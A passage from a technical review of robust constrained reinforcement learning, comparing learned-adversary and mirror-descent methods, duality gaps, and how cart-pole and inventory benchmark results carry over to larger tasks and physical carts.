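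The other remedy replaces the sorted list with a neural network trained as the adversary. The network takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state. It starts close to the nominal model, and after each episode a small update shifts its probabilities to lower the policy's Lagrangian. A second multiplier penalises probabilities outside the $L_1$ balls.

Bossens computes that penalty's gradient on randomly chosen states and actions instead of the ones in the episode. Otherwise the network could reduce its penalty by steering the episode towards states where it is already close to the nominal model, without moving closer to the model in other states.

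Bossens trained each policy for 5,000 episodes and tested it on altered environments. For inventory, these were nine combinations of the mean and standard deviation of demand. The summary score was the penalised return,

$$R_{\text{pen}}=V-w\,\max(0,\ C-d),$$

where $V$ is the return, $C-d$ is the amount by which the constraint-cost exceeds the budget, and the weight $w$ was 500. A policy within its budget simply scores its return. One that earns 100 and exceeds the budget by one item scores −400.

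The other four tests used two navigation tasks on a grid of 25 cells. The policy had to reach the opposite corner quickly while mostly avoiding cells that carry a constraint-cost. The A tests changed the probability that a move succeeds, and the B tests sent some moves to the wrong cell.

| Training | Inventory | Grid 1A | Grid 1B | Grid 2A | Grid 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, not robust | −28,092.3 | −9,443.7 | −8,686.0 | −512.4 | −2,395.5 |
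| Constraint, not robust | −3,977.0 | −133.6 | −123.5 | −259.1 | −1,681.6 |
| Worst case for value | −3,843.1 | −4,825.8 | −4,751.3 | −275.7 | −1,825.0 |
| Worst case for constraint | −7,812.0 | −200.0 | −735.3 | −30.6 | −1,259.3 |
| Worst case for Lagrangian | 31.8 | −190.5 | −273.9 | −316.8 | −1,451.0 |
| Learned adversary | −3,058.6 | −76.7 | −71.9 | −48.1 | −1,437.2 |

On inventory management, only the method that used the worst case for the Lagrangian had a positive score. The learned adversary scored −3,058.6 and the non-robust version scored −3,977.0, but the reported spread of each figure is more than 1,200, so the test doesn't show a clear difference between them. Using the worst case for the value alone made almost no difference, and using it for the constraint alone produced the lowest score of any constrained method.

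The ranking reversed on the first grid, where the learned adversary did best. The method that had done best on inventory mostly stayed within the budget but didn't find the way to the goal, and it did worse than constrained training with no robustness. On the second grid, the method that protects only the constraint did best.

Bossens attributes the difference to how the states connect. In the inventory problem, any stock level can follow any other and each period's demand is independent, so visiting one state too often does little harm. On the first grid, the policy has to learn a whole path, and under the abrupt changes it learned to avoid costly cells without getting closer to the goal. The second grid had much smaller uncertainty sets, with radii below 0.09 compared with up to 0.7 on the first, so starting from the worst case was less of an obstacle. Avoiding constraint-costs was also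 harder there than finding the goal.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiments changed several things at once, including the multiplier, which Bossens started at 50 on inventory and at 1 on the grids. Running the grids with several radii, and inventory with a multiplier that starts at 1, would show which difference mattered. The inventory and grid results are still good evidence that the choice of worst case matters and that the best choice depends on the task, respectively.

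### Mirror descent for the policy and the adversary

Bossens and Nitanda kept the idea of a gradually changing adversary but used mirror descent for both sides. Mirror descent improves the policy while charging it for moving too far from its previous version. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a finite number of actions, the basic update has a simple form:

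$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of the Lagrangian after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose two orders are equally likely and have values of 2 and 1. With $\eta=1$, the better order's probability rises from 50% to 73% after one update and to 88% after two. The change is steady, and no action's probability drops to zero.

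Each round of training first improves the policy on episodes from the adversary's current model. It then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the Lagrangian, keeping them inside the uncertainty set. Finally, it runs separate episodes to measure the constraint-costs and updates the multipliers. One version uses an augmented multiplier, which adds the latest measured constraint-cost to $\lambda$, so the penalty for a violation rises immediately instead of over many rounds.

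Bossens and Nitanda prove that when the algorithm estimates values from simulated episodes, its average error falls in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many samples. The theorem also requires a small uncertainty set. With their settings, the permitted $L_1$ radius is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^4$, which is $10^{-8}$ at a discount factor of 0.99, though the theorem does not specify the constant of proportionality. The guarantee may therefore not cover sets as large as those researchers use in experiments.

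### What the penalised scores mean

Bossens and Nitanda compare three families of algorithm: their own mirror descent policy optimisation (MDPO), PPO, and a Monte Carlo version of mirror descent from earlier work on robust MDPs. They test each with and without a constraint and with and without an adversary, and also test the augmented version of MDPO. They score every policy by penalised return, with a limit of zero on every constraint and a weight of 50 on cart-pole and 500 on inventory.

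On the one-product inventory problem, the robust version of augmented MDPO had an average return of 66.9 and an average penalised return of −838.0 after 400,000 training steps. The difference of 904.9 is the penalty, which is 500 times the violation, so the average violation was about 1.8. The limit is zero, so the policy didn't meet the constraint. No other method scored noticeably better.

Six of the eight constrained methods finished between −837.8 and −838.2, although they came from all three families. The most likely reason is that 1.8 is close to the smallest violation any policy can achieve on this task. If so, the task does not satisfy Slater's condition, so the convergence theorem does not apply. The multiplier would then rise to its cap, and every method would end up only minimising the violation. That would make the problem a poor test of how methods trade reward against safety.

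### Robust and non-robust versions compared

The table gives penalised returns for the constrained methods after the longer training runs. "Lowest" is the score in the worst test environment.

| Method | Cart-pole, mean | Cart-pole, lowest | One product, mean | Three products, mean | Three products, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 29.7 | 21.6 | −838.2 | −7,147 | −11,367 |
| Monte Carlo, robust | 29.1 | 21.9 | −838.1 | −7,147 | −11,311 |
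| PPO | 32.0 | −58.2 | −837.8 | −3,127 | −7,008 |
| PPO, robust | 32.1 | −35.6 | −932.4 | −2,286 | −5,397 |
| MDPO | 36.1 | −17.8 | −838.1 | −1,139 | −5,469 |
| MDPO, robust | 37.3 | 12.3 | −932.5 | −2,198 | −5,526 |
| Augmented MDPO | 35.0 | −28.3 | −838.0 | −1,146 | −4,664 |
| Augmented MDPO, robust | 36.5 | 13.1 | −838.0 | −928 | −3,118 |

On cart-pole, robust training hardly changed the mean score but raised the lowest score in all four pairs, as one would hope from a method that prepares for the worst case. For plain MDPO, the mean rose from 36.1 to 37.3, while the lowest score rose from −17.8 to 12.3. The average violation fell from about 0.13 to 0.04, while return fell by 3 points. In the worst environment, the non-robust policy exceeded the limit by at least 1.06, and the robust policy by at least 0.35.

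Adding the constraint improved penalised returns far more than adding the adversary did. The unconstrained methods drove the cart too fast and had mean penalised returns between −231 and −426, while every constrained method in the table had a positive mean.

Longer training lowered the worst-case scores of both robust MDPO and its non-robust version. After 20,000 steps, the lowest score was 25.3 for the robust version and 8.6 for the non-robust one. By 200,000 steps, both policies earned a higher return but ran closer to the speed limit, and their lowest scores had fallen to 12.3 and −17.8. Stopping training early might therefore give a better worst case.

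Both policies also gave up a lot of reward. Robust MDPO's average return on cart-pole was 39.5 out of a possible 63.4, which is what a policy would earn if the pole fell after 50 of the 100 steps in every episode. Its average constraint-cost was about −1.4, well below the limit of zero. The limit may not require giving up this much reward, because a controller that keeps the pole near upright by pushing left and right in turn moves the cart at an average speed of about 0.1 m/s, below the threshold of 0.15. Testing the four-weight rule from the discussion of conventional baselines would show whether a policy can both keep the pole up and obey the limit.

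On the one-product problem, robustness didn't help in the long run. In Bossens and Nitanda's table, robust MDPO has a penalised return of −932.5 after 400,000 steps, compared with −838.1 for the non-robust version, though they describe the robust version as the best method on this measure. One failed run out of ten, with a score of about −1,780, could produce that difference. The published standard errors don't measure differences between training runs, so they can't show whether this happened or confirm any other ranking in the table.

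On the three-product problem, robust training raised PPO's score by about 840 points and augmented MDPO's by about 220, but lowered plain MDPO's by more than 1,000. Augmented MDPO's gain depended on the schedule for penalizing policy changes. Mirror descent normally penalizes these changes more heavily as training goes on, but Bossens and Nitanda relaxed the penalty again whenever the adversary had changed a lot, so that the policy could adapt. With the two schedules that don't restart, robust augmented MDPO scored −1,294 and −1,213, both worse than the non-robust version's −1,146.

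Robust training had a clearer benefit when the only aim was reward. On the three-product problem, adding the adversary raised unconstrained MDPO's average return from 86.5 to 95.7 and its return in the worst environment from 24.0 to 36.2. The adversary may be more useful without constraints because it has only one quantity to reduce, and its objective doesn't change every time the multiplier does.

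The most consistent result is that constrained MDPO, which combines mirror descent with a learned value estimate, reached a good policy sooner than the other methods, whether or not it trained against an adversary. After 20,000 steps on cart-pole, all four constrained versions of MDPO had mean penalised returns of about 34 to 36, while constrained PPO was between −24 and −39 and the Monte Carlo method was below −250. With ten times as much training, the three families of methods were only a few points apart.

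### When no multiplier gives the right policy

All of these methods assume that some value of the multiplier leads to the right policy. For a single known model, Slater's condition guarantees strong duality, meaning a zero duality gap. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that strong duality can fail for an RCMDP even when Slater's condition holds.

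In a small invented example, a seller can pay for guaranteed delivery or leave delivery to chance, in which case the probability that the goods arrive could be anything from 0 to 1. If the goods arrive, the seller can run a promotion that earns 10. The guarantee and the promotion each use one unit of a budget, and the expected total use must not exceed 1 unit.

Let $q$ be the probability that the seller buys the guarantee, and $r$ the probability of a promotion once the goods are there. Profit is lowest if goods without a guarantee never arrive, while spending is highest if they always do. The seller's problem is therefore

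$$\max_{q,r}\ 10\,qr\quad\text{subject to}\quad q+r\le 1.$$

The best choice is $q=r=\tfrac12$, which guarantees a profit of 2.5. The Lagrangian is $10\,qr-\lambda(q+r-1)$. For any $\lambda$, its maximum is the larger of $10-\lambda$, from always doing both things ($q=r=1$), and $\lambda$, from never doing either ($q=r=0$). This maximum is smallest at $\lambda=5$, where it equals 5, twice the profit the seller can get. Slater's condition holds, because a seller who does neither leaves the whole budget unspent. Training that adjusts $\lambda$ would swing between a policy that spends twice the budget and one that earns nothing.

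The seller could earn 5 by tossing one coin at the start and doing both or neither depending on the result. With a known model, the seller could do equally well by randomizing separately at each decision, taking each action in each state as often as the coin toss would lead to it. Here, the right frequency depends on the unknown model. If goods without a guarantee never arrive, the seller has goods only when the coin chose "both", so $r$ should be 1. If they always arrive, the coin chose "both" in only half of the cases where the seller has goods, so $r$ should be $\tfrac12$.

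Ganguly and colleagues make the same point using occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. With one model, the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so any mixture of two is also possible. With an uncertainty set, the worst model changes with the policy, and the possible occupancy measures no longer form a convex set.

Bossens uses a single worst model for the Lagrangian, which avoids the gap in this example but gives up some protection. At $\lambda=5$, that model is the one in which goods without a guarantee never arrive. Under it, a seller with $q=\tfrac12$ and $r=1$ earns 5 and spends exactly 1, but the same seller spends 1.5 if the goods do arrive. Bossens and Nitanda say that their version of Slater's condition implies a zero gap. This is true for each model alone, but not when one policy has to meet the budget under every model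 in the set.

### Methods without a multiplier

Ganguly and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that gets around the problem by keeping a collection of policies and drawing one at random, which recovers strong duality. Some of these policies may violate the constraint badly, as can happen with any budget on an expected sum.

Another 2024 method, by Sun and colleagues, computes separate worst-case models for the reward and the constraint. As Bossens and Nitanda summarise it, the method then projects the policy back onto the set of policies that meet the constraint. It therefore doesn't need a weight to balance the reward against the constraint.

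Kitamura and colleagues, also in 2024, treated the reward as another constraint. Their epigraph method sets a target return and looks for the policy that minimizes the largest violation of the target or any budget. If that policy meets the target and every budget, the method raises the target. Otherwise, it lowers the target. In the seller's problem, a target of 2.5 is just achievable. With a target of 3, the best policy misses both the target and the budget by about 0.08, so the method lowers the target.

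The search halves the range of possible targets at each step, so one wrong answer makes it discard the half that contains the solution. Each target it tries also requires a full round of robust training.

Ganguly and colleagues remove the search. Their problem has costs instead of rewards. If $J_0$ is the worst-case total of the main cost and $J_n-b_n$ is the amount by which the worst-case constraint-cost $n$ exceeds its budget, they solve

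$$\min_\pi\ \max\Bigl\{\frac{J_0}{\lambda},\ \max_n\,(J_n-b_n)\Bigr\}.$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the largest of these quantities and changes the policy to reduce it, using the same kind of KL-limited update as mirror descent. If the policy clearly exceeds a budget, the algorithm reduces that excess. Otherwise, it reduces the main cost. $\lambda$ is the usual symbol for a multiplier, but here it stays fixed throughout training.

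The size of $\lambda$ determines how much violation the method allows. In the seller's problem, let the main cost be 10 minus the profit. With $\lambda=50$, the solution is $q=r\approx0.57$, which earns 3.2 but exceeds the budget by 0.14. With $\lambda=500$, the profit falls to 2.6 and the excess to 0.015. As $\lambda$ grows, the solution approaches the correct one instead of alternating between two wrong ones.

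If the best policy is known to stay below its budgets by some margin, the new method can tighten each budget by that margin and avoid violations altogether. Ganguly and colleagues prove that it then comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, while Kitamura and colleagues' bound grows slightly faster than $1/\epsilon^4$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps instead of about sixteen. Without a known margin, the new method also needs about $1/\epsilon^4$ steps and may exceed a budget by $\epsilon$.

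The proof relies on a strong assumption about the uncertainty set. For some $\beta$ below 1, every model $P$ in the set must satisfy $\gamma P(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ for every next state $s'$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the adversary can therefore raise a probability by at most about 1% of its nominal value. A 10% chance of an empty shelf could become 10.1%, whereas the $L_1$ balls in Bossens's inventory experiment allowed shifts of 15 to 45 percentage points. Ganguly and colleagues didn't enforce the assumption in their experiments, so their results come from problems that the theorem may not cover.

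On small problems with a finite number of states, the new method was faster than the epigraph method and stayed within the constraint limits. In one of these problems, a swimmer moves among six islands and the constraint-cost must not exceed 42.5. The new method earned 102.1 with a constraint-cost of 42.2. The epigraph method earned more, between 121 and 127, but exceeded the limit with a constraint-cost between 44.8 and 48.1. It also took four to six times as long, depending on the discount factor.

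### The cart-pole test

For cart-pole, Ganguly and colleagues combined their rule with neural networks that estimate the reward and the constraint-cost. Computing a true worst case is impractical there, so they add a penalty to each estimate, proportional to the size of the network's weights. They penalize large weights because these allow the estimate to change steeply from one state to the next, in which case a small error in the next state can make the outcome much worse.

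The tests of the policies added random noise between 0 and 0.04 to the next state. The limit on the total constraint-cost was 200, and an episode could last up to 500 steps.

| Method | Reward | Constraint-cost | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, not robust | 495.2 | 294.6 | 6,816 |
| New method | 494.8 | 177.8 | 5,976 |
| New method, natural gradient | 495.0 | 198.0 | 7,175 |
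| Robust CRPO | 488.1 | 213.5 | 4,276 |
| Epigraph method | 114.8 | 53.8 | 24,029 |

CRPO is an older method that switches between reward and constraint, much like the rule that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use for peak constraints.

The non-robust policy exceeded the limit by almost half, while the new method stayed within it with almost no loss of reward. Robustness helped much more here than Bossens and Nitanda found on cart-pole. Ganguly and colleagues describe their versions as the only ones that met the constraint, but the epigraph method's constraint-cost was also below the limit of 200, though only because the pole fell early. At the same rate per step, a full-length episode would have had a constraint-cost of about 230.

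The noise in this test is unusual because it is never negative. It adds an average of 0.02 to every variable at every step, which is equivalent to a steady drift of 1 m/s in the cart's position. The test therefore mostly measures how well a policy handles a constant push in one direction, and noise centred on zero could give a different ranking. The table also reports averages without any measure of spread, and the natural-gradient version was only 1% below the limit.

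The benefit may also come from a simple safety margin rather than from worst-case training. When the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, the penalty is the same for every state and action. For a given policy, it raises the estimated constraint-cost by a constant, which has the same effect as lowering the budget. A neural network is more complicated, but this explanation is easy to test by training a non-robust policy with a budget of 150 or 170. If that policy also stayed below 200 in the noisy tests, a safety margin would be enough to explain the result.

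## Whether results on small problems hold on larger ones

Ganguly and colleagues' method kept a simulated cart within its limit with almost no loss of reward. Someone who has to control a walking robot or a chain of warehouses would want to know what that result predicts for their task. Results on cart-pole could carry over in three ways. Methods that fail on cart-pole may also fail on the larger task, methods that succeed may also succeed there, and the better of two methods may stay better even if both scores change. Each of these can be true without the others. For instance, if every method passes the small test, passing doesn't show which method is better.

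### Passing the small test

Standard cart-pole is so easy that a policy can solve it without any learning. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) drew the weights of small neural networks at random and ran each network for 20 episodes without training it. They tested 10,000 networks of each of three sizes. The smallest networks have eight weights and, like the four-weight rule described earlier, push right when a weighted sum of the four state variables is positive. More than 3% of these networks solved the task, which means keeping the pole up for an average of over 195 of the 200 steps. At that rate, 100 guesses have a 95% chance of including a solution.

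Guessing worked less well on most of the other small tasks. On the pendulum task, the best of 30,000 guessed networks scored −635, far below the −140 that counts as a good score. Because guessing works well on standard cart-pole, a high score there is weak evidence that an algorithm learns well.

Oller and colleagues tested these networks with fixed physical constants and no constraint. Adding a speed limit and altering the constants makes the task harder, and random guessing could measure how much harder. They tested the 10,000 smallest networks in about three minutes on a 32-core machine. At that speed, testing them at all 16 corners of Bossens and Nitanda's perturbation box would take less than an hour. If 1% of the guesses balanced the pole and obeyed the speed limit at every corner, the constrained task would be nearly as uninformative as the standard one.

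*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao et al., 2018) tested the same methods on cart-pole and on larger tasks, including two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. It compared two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, with and without two additions meant to help when physical constants change. EPOpt, a mild form of worst-case training, learns mainly from the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward. RL² gives the policy a memory so that it can adapt to the constants in each environment.

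Success meant balancing the pole for 195 steps or walking 20 metres. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five runs. "Standard" means that training and testing both used the usual constants, and "unfamiliar" combines three tests with constants outside the training range.

| Method | Cart-pole, standard | Cart-pole, unfamiliar | HalfCheetah, standard | HalfCheetah, unfamiliar | Hopper, standard | Hopper, unfamiliar |
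|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 100 | 94 | 85 | 41 | 15 | 2 |
| PPO | 100 | 86 | 97 | 39 | 86 | 10 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 100 | 74 | 100 | 53 | 59 | 21 |
| PPO with RL² | 87 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2C with RL² | 21 | 0 | 88 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| A2C with EPOpt | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three methods balanced the standard pole in nearly every episode, but their success rates on Hopper were 15%, 59% and 86%. Packer and colleagues also tried a second network design for the methods without RL², making ten combinations of method and network. Seven of the ten balanced the standard pole in at least half the episodes. Of those seven, four also succeeded in at least half the episodes on HalfCheetah, but only two did on Hopper.

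Safety carries over to larger problems no better than reward does. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Even the easy level is much larger than cart-pole, and each run lasted 500 million steps. The table shows how many of the eight tasks each method completed with its constraint-cost below the limit. A win means the method also earned the highest reward of any policy that stayed below the limit.

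| How the method handles the constraint | Safe, easy | Safe, medium | Safe, hard | Wins, easy | Wins, medium | Wins, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplier with faster feedback | 8 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Penalty that grows after violations (P3O) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on each policy update (FOCOPS) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
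| Switching between reward and constraint (CRPO) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Remaining budget added to the state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the easy level, the fixed penalty and the Lagrange multiplier each kept seven tasks safe. At the hard level, the penalty kept two safe and the multiplier kept all eight safe. Choosing the fixed penalty because it is simpler and was equally safe at the easy level would therefore have been a mistake. The multiplier also earned the highest reward on two easy tasks but on none of the harder ones.

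### The order of methods

On cart-pole with unfamiliar constants, A2C did best, followed by PPO and then PPO with EPOpt, which adds worst-case training. On Hopper the order was reversed. Adding EPOpt lowered PPO's success on cart-pole from 86% to 74% but raised it on both robots. Standard deviations across the five runs were about 12 points on cart-pole and up to 17 on Hopper, so neither the drop nor the rise is certain. The reversal between A2C and PPO with EPOpt is larger and less likely to be noise.

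Packer and colleagues suggest that EPOpt needs continuous actions. EPOpt also helped PPO on the pendulum, which is as small a problem as cart-pole but, like the robots, takes a continuous force. If they are right, the cart-pole result is misleading because the task allows only two pushes, not because it is small. A cart-pole with a continuous force, like the one Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used, would then be a better small test for a method meant for robots.

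Results can also differ between two tasks of similar size. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compared two widely used versions of Hopper, one from OpenAI Gym and one from DeepMind's Control Suite. The DeepMind robot has an extra joint, and its episodes continue after a fall. With 30 seeds each, SAC learned to hop in the Gym version, and two methods that learn a model of the robot, MBPO and ALM, did as well or better. In the DeepMind version, SAC did poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Letting Gym episodes continue after a fall made MBPO perform worse but hardly affected SAC or ALM, so the different ending rule explains only part of the gap.

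Voelcker and colleagues conclude that researchers rarely justify their choice of benchmark and have no agreed way to describe what a benchmark represents. The same concern applies to cart-pole, since papers in this field use versions with different actions, noise, episode lengths and constraints. A ranking from one version may not hold on another, let alone on a robot.

The best evidence that small tasks can predict results on larger ones comes from *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020). In 2018, Matteo Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to the deep Q-network (DQN) into one method, Rainbow, and tested it on 57 Atari games. Obando-Ceron and Castro estimate that this took about 34,200 hours on graphics processors. They asked whether Hessel's group would have reached the same conclusions on cart-pole, three other small control tasks and five miniature Atari games.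 They added each improvement to DQN separately, then removed each one from Rainbow. Training on the slowest control task took under two hours on an ordinary processor, so they could run each method 100 times.

The main conclusion held better than the details. Rainbow, which combines all six improvements to DQN, was again the best overall choice. One of the six, predicting the whole distribution of returns instead of the mean, had helped on the Atari games, but on some small tasks both DQN and Rainbow did better without it. When Obando-Ceron and Castro represented that distribution in another way, the new version did worse than Rainbow on the control tasks but better on four of the five miniature games.

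Obando-Ceron and Castro also used the small tasks to predict a result on larger ones. On the small tasks, DQN learned much better when it minimised squared errors than when it used the usual Huber loss, which gives large errors less weight. They then ran 60 full Atari games and found that squared errors with Adam, a newer optimiser, worked far better than the original settings. With the original optimiser, the Huber loss tended to work better, which explains why DQN's designers chose it. The Atari test is stronger evidence than the Rainbow comparison, whose large-scale result they already knew when they began.

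Researchers have also used small tasks to invent algorithms. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a learning rule that a computer found by training on toy problems. Policies trained with this rule reached superhuman scores on 14 Atari games. However, the rule trailed A2C on Atari overall, even though it had beaten A2C on the toy problems. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, started a similar search from DQN and found two algorithms that also worked well on Atari games.

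None of these studies involved robust constrained training. Bossens and Nitanda's results allow a rough check, because they ran the same eight constrained methods on cart-pole and on the three-product inventory. The methods' rankings by mean penalised return on the two tasks have a correlation of about 0.85, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On both tasks, all four versions of mirror descent beat both versions of PPO, which beat both Monte Carlo versions. The order within the mirror descent family changed, and robust MDPO fell from first place on cart-pole to fourth on inventory. The effect of adding an adversary, which was smaller than the differences between families, therefore did not carry over to the inventory task.

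Results on the one-product inventory problem were a poor guide to results on the three-product one. The six methods that had practically tied with one product ranged from −928 to −7,147 with three. Larger operations problems also vary in difficulty. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) ran several leading safe algorithms on nine tasks modelled on industrial planning and found that current methods could manage some tasks but not others.

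### What the large suites add

Papers that introduce a robust method usually report that it outperforms others on both small and large tasks. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, reports that its method matched or beat the alternatives on cart-pole and on larger robots as physical constants changed. The exception was a balancing task with a very heavy cart, where most methods failed. Because these results come from people who developed one of the methods compared, independent comparisons are more informative.

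In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a suite of more than 60 tasks in which users can disturb a policy's readings, its actions or the environment. Their main experiments used robots larger than cart-pole. On a two-legged walker, they added random noise to the actions or to the constraint cost that the learner observed. CRPO deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO, a related method, was more robust and even performed better with noise than without it. On Ganguly and colleagues' cart-pole, a robust version of CRPO had missed its limit by only 7%. The two studies used different versions of CRPO and different kinds of noise, but coming close to the limit on cart-pole clearly did not ensure that CRPO would do well on the walker.

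Chen, Hu and colleagues made a broader comparison in *RobustRLlib* (October 2026). They trained 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, then tested them under 220 perturbations of various kinds and sizes. On a scale where two fixed reference policies score 0 and 100, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations and by 5.1 under the most severe. Mankowitz and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on cart-pole, perhaps because their robust policies had trained on some of the large perturbations.

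The ranking in this comparison depended on the task and the fault. Domain randomisation with SAC was best against altered physics and delays. A version of PPO trained against false sensor readings was best against sensor errors and also against disturbed actions, though it was not designed for them. If large tasks rank methods differently, no small task can predict all of their rankings. Rankings also changed within this field's own tests. The order reversed between Bossens's inventory and navigation tasks, and in gym-invmgmt it changed with the rules of evaluation.

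Some reversals are probably accidents of tuning or chance. On one CRAX task, changing one PPO setting raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the 95% margin of error on a method's average score was about 90% of the score with two seeds and 22% with five. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, shows that methods that rank highest with abundant training data do not necessarily rank highest with little, and that researchers who assumed otherwise drew wrong conclusions.

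### Failing the small test

Many researchers use cart-pole to screen out methods, reasoning that one that can't balance a pole won't control a robot. Packer and colleagues' results support this only weakly. All three combinations that failed on the standard pole in most episodes also failed on Hopper, and two of them failed on HalfCheetah. But eight of the ten combinations failed on Hopper, so failing on cart-pole added little information.

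The exception was A2C with RL², which succeeded in 21% of episodes on cart-pole and 88% on HalfCheetah. Its memory covered two episodes. When Packer and colleagues reduced this to one, the same method succeeded in 99.9% of episodes on cart-pole and 81% on HalfCheetah, so the cart-pole failure came from one setting. PPO is a clearer counterexample on another small task. With the same kind of network, it never succeeded on the standard pendulum but reached 97% on HalfCheetah and 86% on Hopper.

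A failure on a small problem is a better guide to larger ones when its cause is known. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole tests, delayed pushes made nearly every episode fail because a balancing pole needs constant correction. Chen and colleagues found that delays cut their strongest policies' scores by about two-thirds on Hopper, where a hopping robot also has to keep its balance. On an object-pushing task, a displaced goal did more harm than delay. The cart-pole result therefore gives reason to expect similar trouble in other machines that fall over when control is late, but much less reason to worry about delays in a warehouse.

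Failures proved mathematically also carry over to larger problems. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use an example with one active state to prove that adjusting a multiplier can miss the best policy under a peak constraint. The method has the same weakness on a larger problem that contains the same choice, though the loss may be small if the choice seldom matters. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends small artificial problems for working out which situations make an algorithm fail, but advises against using a few environments to rank algorithms in general. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, similarly urges researchers to put less effort into showing high scores and more into understanding how methods learn.

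### Short runs of the large task

Someone interested in a particular large task can also do short training runs on that task instead of using a smaller problem. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained one algorithm with small amounts of computing on two video-game-like tasks. They used those runs to accurately predict how well the algorithm would perform, and which settings would work best, with up to 100 times as much computing. The predictions were more reliable when they measured performance with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, instead of average return.

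Their study covers one algorithm and neither constraints nor model error, so it doesn't show that short runs would rank robust methods correctly. Short runs at least keep the robot, the actions and the constraint the same, which cart-pole can't do. They also need little enough computing to be practical. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, calculate that rigorous comparisons of performance often need more computing than researchers have, and argue for adding another kind of experiment. For a robust constrained method, a sensible sequence would be to use cart-pole or a small inventory to find out why it fails, then compare the remaining methods in short runs of the intended task, with several seeds and the same tuning effort for each.

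## Whether results carry over to machines and warehouses

Short training runs on the intended task still take place in a simulator, so only trials outside it can show whether the results hold on a real cart or in a real warehouse. A few researchers have run learned policies on physical cart-poles, and Amazon and Alibaba have published results from letting learned policies order real stock. None of these policies was trained on an RCMDP, so the trials test whether learned policies work outside simulation but provide little evidence about robust constrained methods.

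### How a laboratory cart differs

In standard cart-pole, each push has a force of 10 newtons at any speed. A real motor receives a voltage and pushes less as the cart speeds up. With the constants that Xu and Tran list for their cart, 10 volts produces a force of about 17 newtons on a stationary cart, but friction and the motor's own resistance reduce this by about 13 newtons for each metre per second of speed. Their track is also much shorter. They describe a position 0.4 metres from the centre as dangerously close to the end, whereas the standard task lets the cart move up to 2.4 metres from the centre.

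The standard equations also had an error in their treatment of friction. Barto, Sutton and Anderson's 1983 version included friction between cart and track, but as a force of constant size. In 2007 Răzvan Florian pointed out that this friction depends on how hard the cart presses on the track, which changes as the pole moves:

$$N=Mg-m\ell\bigl(\ddot\theta\sin\theta+\dot\theta^2\cos\theta\bigr).$$

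During balancing, the pole's motion changes $N$ by only a percent or two, but during swing-up it can change $N$ much more. If the cart stands still while the pole falls from upright, $N$ at the bottom of the swing is 27% above the resting value with the standard constants and 59% above with Xu and Tran's heavier pole. Gymnasium's cart-pole has no friction, so the correction doesn't affect it. Xu and Tran make friction proportional to the cart's speed, which leaves out the effect of the load.

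### Trials on physical carts

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) trained balancing policies in simulation and ran them on a laboratory cart without further training. They trained one policy with PPO on a single nominal model that used the manufacturer's constants. They trained the others on randomised constants, using either EPOpt (the mild form of worst-case training described earlier) or a new method, SPOTA.

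SPOTA estimates how much return a policy would lose on an unfamiliar system. It trains a candidate policy on one random collection of simulators and several reference policies on other collections. It then measures how much each reference policy outperforms the candidate on the simulators that reference policy was trained on. If the estimated loss is too large, SPOTA repeats the process with more simulators.

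On the real cart, a separate controller swung the pole up and the learned policy then took over for eight seconds. The policy trained on the nominal model failed in all ten trials, although it had solved the task in simulation. Policies trained with randomisation worked on the real cart in most cases, with or without EPOpt's emphasis on bad cases, so the results support randomisation more than worst-case training.

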